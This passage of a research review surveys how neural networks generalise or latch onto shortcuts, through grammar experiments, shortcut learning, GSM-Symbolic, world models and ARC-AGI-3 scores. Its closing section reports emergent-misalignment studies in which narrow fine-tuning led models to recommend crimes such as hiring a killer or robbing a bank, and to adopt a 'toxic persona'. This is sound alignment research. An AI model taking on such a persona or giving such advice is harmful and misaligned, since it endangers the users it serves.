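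With moderately large pools of chains, networks that had learned to count later switched to memorising the chains. The delay before this switch grew with the size of the pool, and on that trend it would become infinite at some finite number of chains. Gibson and colleagues suggest that beyond this second threshold the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it keeps counting indefinitely. They could not confirm this directly, because the training loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended.

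If they are right, the two sides of the regression dispute may have studied different ranges of pool size. With enough training, models would memorise the smaller pools but never the larger ones. The 2023 threshold resembles the second limit more than the first, because it is the pool size above which further training stops favouring memorisation. Nobody has yet identified both thresholds in regression.

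### The nearest noun or the true subject

Like the two predictors for regression, which disagree only on new tasks, two grammar rules can agree on every training sentence. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" into the present tense. The verb must agree with the subject, "zebra", but agreement with the nearest noun, "peacock", also gives "smiles". In every training sentence the two nouns were both singular or both plural. The test used sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", where agreement with the nearest noun gives the wrong answer, "smile".

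The researchers varied the proportions of two sentence types while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. In right-branching sentences, the misleading noun was in a short phrase, as in "The keys to the cabinet are here". In centre-embedded sentences, a clause with its own verb interrupted the main sentence, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". They trained 50 models on each mixture. The models trained on the same mixture differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

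All the models reached 100% on test sentences of the familiar kind. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models scored below chance on the right-branching sentences that separate the two rules, and about at chance on the centre-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50%, most models came to succeed on both.

Qin and colleagues think that centre-embedded sentences favour the correct rule because the interrupting clause can have any length and has its own verb. A model that tracks only nearby words handles such sentences badly. But models learned the rule better from clauses like "that unlock the cabinet", where "keys" is the subject of both verbs, than from clauses like "that the bear uses", which contain a second subject. This result doesn't fit the explanation well, and it suggests that practice at linking a distant verb to the main subject may matter more than keeping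 track of several subjects at once.

In a companion task, models turned statements into questions by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Doesn't". None of the 50,000 training questions distinguished these two rules. The models also copied 50,000 statements word for word, and only these statements differed between runs.

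| Copied statements | Result on questions that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| all right-branching | about 25% correct, as with guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0% correct, because the models moved the first verb |
| more even mixtures | stable runs at 0% or 100%, and many unstable ones |
| all centre-embedded | a strong preference for the correct rule |

Models thus learned how to form questions by copying statements. Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made models considerably less likely to learn the correct rule.

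### Different rules from different seeds

With mixed statements, the random seed could determine which rule a model learned. Some runs settled on the correct rule and others on the first-verb rule, despite having the same training data and similar training losses. Many more never settled. Their accuracy on the separating questions swung widely between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, while their scores on familiar questions stayed perfect. Averaging such runs can give an intermediate score that none of the stable models has.

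Qin and colleagues then varied the number of different sentence structures instead of the mixture. All 50,000 copied statements were centre-embedded. Two sentences counted as having the same structure if they differed only in their words.

| Different structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | stable training, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable training |
| 50 or more | stable training and the correct rule |

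A model that had copied only one structure applied the correct rule to questions with that structure or a similar one. On very different structures, it was right about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The number of sentences was the same throughout, so many examples did not make up for few structures.

Training is therefore unstable at intermediate variety for a different reason than in the mixtures, where seeds split between rules. With 5 to 20 structures, memorising each one separately no longer works well, but the shared pattern is still too weak for the model to adopt it reliably. The mixtures had many structures, but their two sentence types favoured different rules. Gibson and colleagues' networks also split by seed without a mixture of sentence types. With 94 chains, close to the threshold, some of 64 runs learned to count early and others still had not after 50,000 steps.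 In both studies, chance seems to matter most when two solutions are almost equally favoured.

### Varied data and competing data

These experiments suggest that varied data with one shared cause should make a model more likely to learn a single rule, while data that mix several competing causes should divide it between rules. The question-formation results support this, because the researchers changed the number of structures and the mixture of sentence types separately. Adding structures led to stable training, while mixing sentence types led to instability and different outcomes across random seeds.

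However, "cause" is misleading here, because one grammar produced both types of sentence and the correct rule applies to both. The two types have competing effects because right-branching sentences, though consistent with the correct rule, make the shortcut easy to learn. Data from a single source can therefore push a model towards different solutions.

Every task in the regression pool is a separate cause with its own hidden numbers, but the model does not have to choose between them. The pairs at the start of each sequence indicate which task applies, and ridge regression handles them all. In Krestnikov's mathematical data, by contrast, the same problem appeared with a right and a wrong solution, and nothing in the problem showed which would follow. The outcome seems to depend on whether one solution can serve all the examples and whether the model can learn it sooner than the alternatives.

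Models trained on varied data can still learn the wrong rule. In a further experiment, 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, and the researchers increased the number of structures only among the remaining 1%. The models again went from memorising, through instability, to a stable but wrong rule. Variety had encouraged them to adopt a general rule, and the dominant sentence type determined which rule they adopted.

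The kind of variety matters as well. Earlier studies found that small transformers can use a familiar word in a new position but struggle to do the same with a familiar phrase structure. For example, a model that has met phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects may misinterpret "The pizza in the oven burned". *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) attributes this to the test datasets, which contain many different words but few ways of building a phrase. In its analysis, "a cat" and "the mice" are the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" is a different one.

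They varied both kinds of diversity in existing datasets, including more than a hundred versions of a simple command language. Greater diversity was associated with better generalisation to the same degree for words and structures. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that new words in an old structure are not enough, and suggests that phrase structures are not inherently harder for transformers.

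All these models were small and trained on artificial data, so their thresholds cannot be applied to large language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, let alone count them. The swings in OLMo3's answers during pre-training resemble those in the question-formation models, since scores on standard tests stayed steady while answers that distinguished between two solutions changed sharply. But the OLMo3 study did not vary the number of tasks or structures, so we cannot tell from it whether more variety would have stopped the swings. Larger collections of text also usually contain more variety, as Moisio and colleagues note, so it is hard to tell how much of a large model's success on new tasks comes from variety and how much from quantity.

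## Where learned rules fail outside familiar data

A model may learn to make verbs agree with the nearest noun. Training it on sentences where this gives the wrong verb could, in principle, correct it. But the model might memorise those sentences and keep using the shortcut everywhere else. It would then make no mistakes on its training data, so its gradients would shrink and further training would not move it towards the correct rule.

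### Shortcuts with memorised counterexamples

Suppose a learner has to tell cows from camels in 100 photographs. In 95 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand, and in the other five the backgrounds are swapped. Looking at the animal gives the right answer for all 100 photographs, while looking at the background gives the right answer for only 95. The five swapped photographs are exceptions to the background shortcut but not to the rule of looking at the animal, so it is clearer to call them counterexamples to the shortcut.

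A linear model shows when a learner will prefer the shortcut. The animal contributes an input of size 1 and the background, which is easier to learn from, an input of size 5. Each photograph also has private details that no other photograph shares, with a combined strength of s. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit all 100 labels exactly, which means minimising

w₁² + w₂² + 95 · ((1 − w₁ − 5w₂)/s)² + 5 · ((1 − w₁ + 5w₂)/s)²

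Here w₁ is the weight on the animal and w₂ is the weight on the background. The last two terms are the private weights for the 95 typical photographs and the five counterexamples. These private weights make up any shortfall left by the shared weights. In the table, a positive score means the model classifies a new photograph correctly.

| Strength of private details | Weight on animal | Weight on background | Score, new typical photograph | Score, new swapped photograph |
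|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.53 |

All three models label every training photograph correctly. Without private details, the model cannot memorise, so it has to use the animal to label the five counterexamples correctly. With strong private details, it memorises the counterexamples and labels a new cow on sand as a camel. Its squared weights add up to only 0.18, compared with 1 for a model that uses only the animal. It would still score 95% on a test set with the same mixture of backgrounds.

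More data can change the outcome, as it did in grokking, because the model has to store more for each answer it memorises. With 10,000 photographs in the same proportions, private details of strength 10 produce the weights in the middle row, and the model gets the swapped photographs right.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied this mechanism in a similar setting, with a background that matched the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. Their model always learned the background first. When the examples had no private features, it then shifted its weight to the animal to fit the counterexamples. With private features, it instead memorised the counterexamples and kept relying on the background. The researchers also proved that a linear model can fit all its training data and still follow the background on practically every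 new example. This requires many private features and a background signal that is strong compared with them, but the background needs to match the label in only slightly more than half of the training data.

Bayat and colleagues cite networks meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays that relied instead on cues such as whether the patient was standing or lying down.

### Making the counterexamples count

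The remedy in the same paper, memorisation-aware training, uses the fact that a memorised answer disappears when the example is left out. Two auxiliary networks each train on a random half of the data and then predict the labels of the other half. Where the shortcut works, these held-out predictions are mostly right, and on the counterexamples they are mostly wrong. The main network then trains with

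prediction = softmax(f(x) + log p(x))

where f(x) is the network's own list of scores for the possible labels, p(x) is the list of held-out probabilities after a correction for systematic errors, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the held-out probability of the right label is 0.9, a network that adds nothing of its own has a loss of only 0.11 on that example. If it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30, about 22 times as high. The shortcut's successes are thus already accounted for, and most of what remains to be learned is in the counterexamples.

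Bayat and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets, and measured accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst. In Waterbirds, for example, one difficult group is water birds on land. The table shows results when the program was not given each example's group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% |
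| CelebA (faces) | 54.3% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 67.2% | 68.1% |

The gains are large for pictures and modest for text. An earlier method that also relied on held-out mistakes did about as well on the pictures and better on the online comments, with 72.2%. So the benefit seems to come mainly from finding the counterexamples and giving them more influence, rather than from this formula. On Waterbirds, the new method also lowered memorisation scores, which were highest for the rare combinations under ordinary training.

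Private features can sometimes help. When Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy data, weak private features let the model store the noise and still learn the true curve. Stronger ones led it to memorise at the expense of the curve. With none, the model had to bend its curve through every noisy point and did badly on new points. Similarly, in the Rules-and-Facts model, a moderate amount of storage protected the rule and too much weakened it.

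### New names, numbers and details

If a model has memorised the answers to a mathematics test, or relies on the wording of its questions, changing the surface details of the questions should lower its score. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers, kept the required reasoning the same, and tested 25 language models on the resulting questions.

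Most models did somewhat worse on the variants than on the original questions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and accuracy fell further when the researchers made the questions longer. Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst versions was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

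That spread is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than it looks. Each version has only 100 questions, so a model with an 80% chance of solving each one would, by luck, show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 versions. The lower average is harder to dismiss. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the scores on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some original questions had leaked into the training data. But the 21 results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If these happened to be slightly easier than the variants, all the models would benefit.

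Faulty questions could also cause a drop, so the researchers checked ten samples of each template by hand and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had solved. They also kept the new numbers close to the original range so that harder arithmetic would not explain the drop.

The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a detail that sounds relevant but makes no difference. An invented example is a question about the number of pencils in three boxes of 12, with the added detail that five are shorter than the rest. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so "use every number" is a surface pattern that usually fits them, but here it can lead to wrongly subtracting five. Including examples with similar distractions in the prompt did not solve the problem. A pupil might also assume that a teacher mentions the short pencils for a reason, so part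 of the drop may reflect a reasonable guess about what the question means.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning. Their results don't establish this, because an imperfect reasoner would also make more mistakes on longer questions, and the new names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy. The percentages describe models from 2024 and should not be applied to those from 2026.

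Later models still show some sensitivity to wording. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues in which GPT-5, released in August 2025, followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. This does not repeat the earlier test, because the model is newer and the task is following instructions rather than mathematics. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset built from grammatical transformations. The language models it studied learned abstract structures, and this learning correlated with performance on complex reasoning tasks, but their ability to combine the structures in new ways remained limited.

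### Reasoning at an unfamiliar length

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps can look as if the model is applying a general procedure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested whether the procedure still works when the task, length or format of a problem changes. It used small models trained from scratch on artificial strings, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen in training.

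Models trained on strings of length four did excellently on new strings of that length, but their performance declined as strings got shorter or longer than that. In their written reasoning, the models added or removed symbols to make the reasoning as long as it had been in training. They had learned a fixed length as part of the task, although the transformations did not require one.

Training on a small amount of data containing the unfamiliar elements quickly restored performance on them. The extra examples may have made the new cases familiar, or the models may already have had most of the procedure and needed only a little evidence about how far it applies. If the second explanation is correct, "mirage" is too strong a word.

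Training problems that are all the same length also give a model no evidence that length can vary. Large language models train on problems of many lengths, so the experiment shows what can go wrong without that variety, but it does not measure how often commercial models fail this way. If longer problems also require longer answers, a model may fail the test because it reaches its output limit, even when its method would still work.

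### Street maps and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule behind correct predictions in a domain whose structure they knew. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys, without showing them a map. The models learned to propose turns that were almost always legal.

A stricter test is whether a model allows the same onward journeys after any two routes to the same corner, and different sets of onward journeys after routes to different corners. A model with an accurate map should pass, but the models often failed. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' answers implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over others in physically impossible ways.

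The false map hardly mattered on ordinary journeys, but models trained on efficient routes often failed once a detour took them off the expected path. Predicting typical journeys well had not required an accurate map, and their training data had rarely included other kinds of journey. A model trained on random journeys did better after detours, presumably because its data combined the streets in more varied ways.

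Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict orbits in simulated solar systems that obey Newton's laws, and its predictions were very accurate. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. If its orbit predictions had relied on Newton's law of gravitation, a little fine-tuning should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly. Instead, its answers implied a strange formula that changed with the sample of solar systems.

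This is good evidence that the model had no ready-made law of force, but it may still have learned something general about orbits. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and could have predicted positions from that, decades before Newton explained the orbits by a force. A model can likewise learn a rule for its training task without learning the deeper one that would carry over to other tasks. The test is also indirect, since fine-tuning might fail to use what the model has learned.

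Amarel and colleagues' fluid simulators likewise made good predictions without learning the one law behind their data.

### The same picture from two networks

A network can also give the right answer to every possible question and still be badly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this is common. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split one idea into several mechanisms (fracture) and to mix up things that should vary independently (entanglement). A fractured network might use one mechanism to count bricks and another to count apples, while an entangled network might be unable to change the hair colour in a portrait without changing the trees behind it. Ideally, a network would have a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears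 once and independent features are kept separate.

The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each neuron inside the network can also be drawn as a picture of how strongly it responds at each position.

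The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures, each drawn by a small network. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, a user picked the most interesting as parents, and a program produced the next generation by changing the weights and connections of the parents' networks. Users did not have to aim for a particular picture. One line of breeding led to a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues took this network's structure, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

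The two networks were organised differently inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final picture. Changing single weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole image. The researchers still found this disorder when they used a more standard type of neuron and when they examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

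The contrast shows that identical behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. It tells us less about how networks generalise, because the trained network had seen every pixel, leaving no new cases to test it on. The comparison also favours the bred network, because Picbreeder's users chose pictures whose descendants varied in interesting ways, which rewarded the kind of meaningful variation that the weight tests measure. The trained network had only one picture to learn from, and nothing in its training rewarded a design that could also produce other skulls. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all uses of gradient descent produce this disorder, and they present the skull as an analogy for large models.

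Kumar and colleagues give a small, old example from a language model. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten each time instead of nine. The objects clearly affected the sum, but GPT-3 may have had separate counting mechanisms or a single one that the animals disrupted. Newer models seldom make such mistakes. Kumar and colleagues argue that the fracture may remain even so, as it does in the skull example, which makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour alone.

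### Training for regular representations

Two follow-up studies from the same circle of researchers ask whether better-organised networks learn better. Sheppard and colleagues added a small helper network that tries to compress the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network pays a penalty for whatever the helper cannot reconstruct:

total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

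The helper trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best, because the penalty would stop working if it learned to reconstruct everything. The main network then has to make the rest of the activity more regular. In networks that drew a butterfly, this produced neurons with more symmetrical patterns for some random seeds, but not all.

For the numerical test, which measured grokking, the researchers trained a transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recorded when it reached 99% accuracy on the other half. The table gives the median over eight runs.

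| Training | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Fastest version of the helper | 8,000 | 11,000 |

The method reduces the number of training steps by factors of about 12 and 114, although each step takes more computation. It is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs behind the 11,000 figure did not grok within four million steps, and another version of the helper succeeded in only one of eight runs without weight decay.

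In some versions, a control helper with random, fixed weights also made grokking two to three times as fast, although it had learned nothing about regular patterns. Part of the benefit may therefore come from squeezing the activity towards a few dimensions, rather than from what a helper has learned. The held-out problems came from the same table as the training problems, so the experiment shows that the network found a rule sooner but does not test whether the rule extends to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

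Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested what happens when a network trains further on only part of its domain. Their simplest task was the function y = |x|, which has the same values on both sides of zero. A network can compute it as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and then scale the result with one shared weight. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.25 flattens both sides at once. Lehman and Stanley built such a network by hand and trained others by gradient descent to fit the same function. They then trained all the networks on positive numbers only, towards the flatter slope and back again, 20 times over. The hand-built network still gave nearly correct answers for negative numbers at the end, whereas the ordinary networks had become much worse at them.

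The advantage depended on the new material. It shrank when the slope changed in one jump instead of small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit the symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the ordinary ones. Similarly, the Picbreeder networks kept the rest of the skull intact while repeatedly learning to open its mouth, but not while learning to paint an X on one side of its face.

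The Picbreeder networks have unusual structures, so the researchers also changed the representation in networks with a standard design. In one butterfly task, a penalty that encouraged left-right symmetry during the original training reduced later forgetting by 47%. Encouraging the wrong symmetry, between top and bottom, increased forgetting. This experiment is more convincing than the comparison with the Picbreeder networks because it changes the representation directly.

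A network could pass this test without being unified. If it had completely separate mechanisms for positive and negative numbers, it would be fractured, but training it on positive numbers would not change the mechanism for negative ones, so it would forget nothing. The ordinary networks forgot because their two sides interfered with each other. The results are therefore stronger evidence that entanglement is harmful than that fracture is.

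### Transformers that keep independent parts separate

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and a single token stood for the combination. Nothing about any of the 432 tokens indicated that it stood for several symbols.

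To predict the next token, a model has to track what the sequence so far implies about the processes. Each process has three underlying states, and two numbers are enough to describe how likely each state is, because the three probabilities sum to 1. A model that treats the five processes as one system has to distinguish 3⁵ = 243 joint states, which takes 242 numbers. A model that tracks each process separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10.

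At the start of training, the models' activity was spread over about 100 dimensions. By the end, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of its variation. The theory predicts 10 for separate tracking and 135 for joint tracking. The dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles, so the model could change its estimate for one process with little effect on the others. Larger models with room for the joint description gave similar results.

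The researchers then randomly replaced some of the tokens, so that separate tracking no longer gave the best predictions. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed at that size when there was little noise, but later expanded when there was more, which improved the predictions. At least early in training, the models were biased toward the simple description even though it made their predictions less accurate.

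Shai and colleagues, replying directly to Kumar and colleagues, see this as a reason for optimism about representations, but the two studies tested different things. The transformers kept independent processes apart, so they were not entangled as the skull network was. Counting dimensions does not reveal fracture, where a network computes the same idea in several places. The transformers' data were also unusually favourable, with five cleanly separate parts in endless combinations, while the skull network had one picture. Neither study tested its networks on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

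Sheppard and colleagues suggest that both sides could be right about large language models. Researchers have found orderly internal patterns for well-covered subjects such as counting, colours and the days of the week, but the patterns for subjects with little training data may remain fractured. That would fit the effect of variety in the small models that learned to form questions, but nobody has yet compared well-covered and poorly covered subjects inside a large model in this way.

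### Unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-3

While researchers debated these failures, the best models became much better at working out rules they had not been given. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the actions do and what the goal is. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), humans can solve all the environments, while the highest-scoring leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

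| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September figure of 62.7% comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's report on GPT-6 Astra. It was measured with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the environments. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which includes features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure for comparisons with other models. The 37-point difference means that some of the model's failures with the standard harness came from how it kept track of what it had already seen, rather than from an inability to discover rules.

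Memorised answers probably do not explain the rise, because the foundation does not publish the environments used for scoring, and the model must act on what it observes during the game. The rise is therefore evidence against any claim that language models can only repeat reasoning steps from their training data. Such conclusions from 2024 do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

The scores are less informative about how the models do it. Developers may have trained them on many other games and puzzles, in which case a new environment would differ from those only in its details, like a new regression task for a transformer that has seen thousands. That variety would have widened the range of cases the models can handle, but the range would still have limits. A player can also complete a game with a partly wrong rule if the error never matters on the way to the goal, just as Vafa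 and colleagues' models completed ordinary taxi journeys with a false map. To detect such an error, the testers would have to let a model solve an environment and then change the layout while keeping the rule, which is equivalent to closing a street on a taxi journey.

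## When fine-tuning on narrow data changes behaviour broadly

Vafa and colleagues' taxi models learned something narrower than the street map behind their data. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, can instead teach the model something too broad. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand pieces of faulty code may begin recommending crimes to people who ask for everyday advice.

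The usual explanation is that pre-training text comes from many kinds of people, so to predict it well, a model has to represent how a careful engineer, a con man or a film villain would continue it. If one such character could have written every example in a new dataset, training can fit all the examples at once by making that character more prominent, instead of changing the answer to each one separately.

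Gradient averaging favours the shared change even if it helps each example only slightly. Suppose 6,000 examples have gradients of length 1, each with a component of 0.05 in the direction that strengthens the character, and share nothing else. The sum of these gradients has a component of 300 in that direction, which lowers the loss on any one example by 0.05 × 300 = 15 units. The part of the sum specific to that example lowers its loss by only about 1.

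This explains why the model doesn't store the examples one by one, but not why the change spreads so far. "Write insecure code" fits all 6,000 examples as well as "be an assistant who harms people" does. Data that contain only programming can't separate these two solutions, just as sums below 50 can't separate addition from the two-digit shortcut.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security holes. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the answers did not warn the user about these holes.

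According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code in over 80% of cases. The model also gave harmful answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model. One answer advised a bored user to take expired medicine, and another suggested hiring a killer to deal with an unsatisfactory husband.

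*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the study's control conditions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the harmful answers, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code framed as educational, which suggests that faulty code alone is not enough to cause them. The models apparently picked up what the examples implied about the assistant, which is being helpful if it writes insecure code for a lesson but careless or hostile if it slips such code into someone else's program.

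The researchers measured the 20% rate on selected questions that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, so it is not a rate for ordinary conversation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared these questions with two other sets, including one of 1,414 everyday requests. The original questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers. Even on those, the retrained GPT-4o answered acceptably about four times out of five, so the new character had not simply replaced the old one.

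### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for such a character inside the model. They first reproduced the effect with wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each dataset had 6,000 questions. Every wrong-answer dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. The wrong answers followed no common procedure, unlike the false algebra rules in Krestnikov's data, but they were all answers a competent, well-meaning adviser would not give.

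The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate patterns, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million patterns, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most during fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activity. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

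A small amount of good data also reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code model for 35 more steps, with four correct examples in each, and misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. So few examples could hardly have corrected thousands of separately stored answers. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that a model can keep the narrow habit after the broad change has been reversed.

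The effect also occurs without examples to imitate. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, it too became misaligned, even though a reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy persona".

When good data was mixed with bad, misalignment appeared only once the share of bad data was large enough. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The toxic persona pattern was already more active at 5%, although tests found no misalignment at that level. One explanation of the data may therefore strengthen within the model well before it determines any answers.

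A single villainous character is too simple an explanation, though. Several of the other nine patterns involve sarcasm or satire. Different datasets also led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched any one pattern.

A competing explanation is that further training damages whatever made the model behave well, a view reflected in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, "How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs". Such erosion can't explain why a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary model when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad advice. Before that fine-tuning, it scored only 7% on the misalignment test, because of a few narrow failings.

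### What kind of data brings out the character

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the explanation in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers at rates of 17% to 35%. After fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects, the rate never exceeded 0.42%.

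In the largest model, adding a single "harmful jailbreak persona" pattern raised the rate from near zero to 62%, higher than after any fine-tuning. Randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect. But only about a fifth of the patterns the researchers had picked as likely causes worked, and a pattern's rise in activity during fine-tuning did not predict the size of its effect. The experiment shows that adding some patterns is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning works through them.

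Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful patterns, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A shared character therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and either the question-and-answer format or the wording of model-written text must contribute.

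The format seems the more likely of the two. Zhang and colleagues compared the highest-voted and most down-voted human answers to each of a set of chemistry questions from a public website. Human wording did not prevent the effect. The down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted answers also caused some, which the persona explanation does not predict. Some of the damage may come from unfamiliar data of any quality disturbing the model's earlier training.

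### Why the broad solution can be easier to learn

A model could fit the data with a narrow solution, such as giving bad advice only about money. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2026 that the broad solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites a related finding that the generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss.

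One plausible reason is that the narrow solution has to combine the harmful behaviour with a condition that confines it to one subject. The fine-tuning data contain no examples from other subjects that would reward learning this condition. The broad solution does not need the condition and can use a character that the model already represents. This resembles Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which training favours the more efficient of two circuits that do the same job, except that here the more efficient solution is the unwanted one. It would also explain why some defences mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, since these supply the missing cases.

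Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions, so most were probably noise. In most runs, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became. The search covered one dataset and one kind of adjustment, so it does not rule out a narrow solution.

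Before any fine-tuning, the original model's internal activity on a question predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were after fine-tuning. Questions that the model represented more like the training questions also tended to shift in more similar directions.

### Predicting the spread

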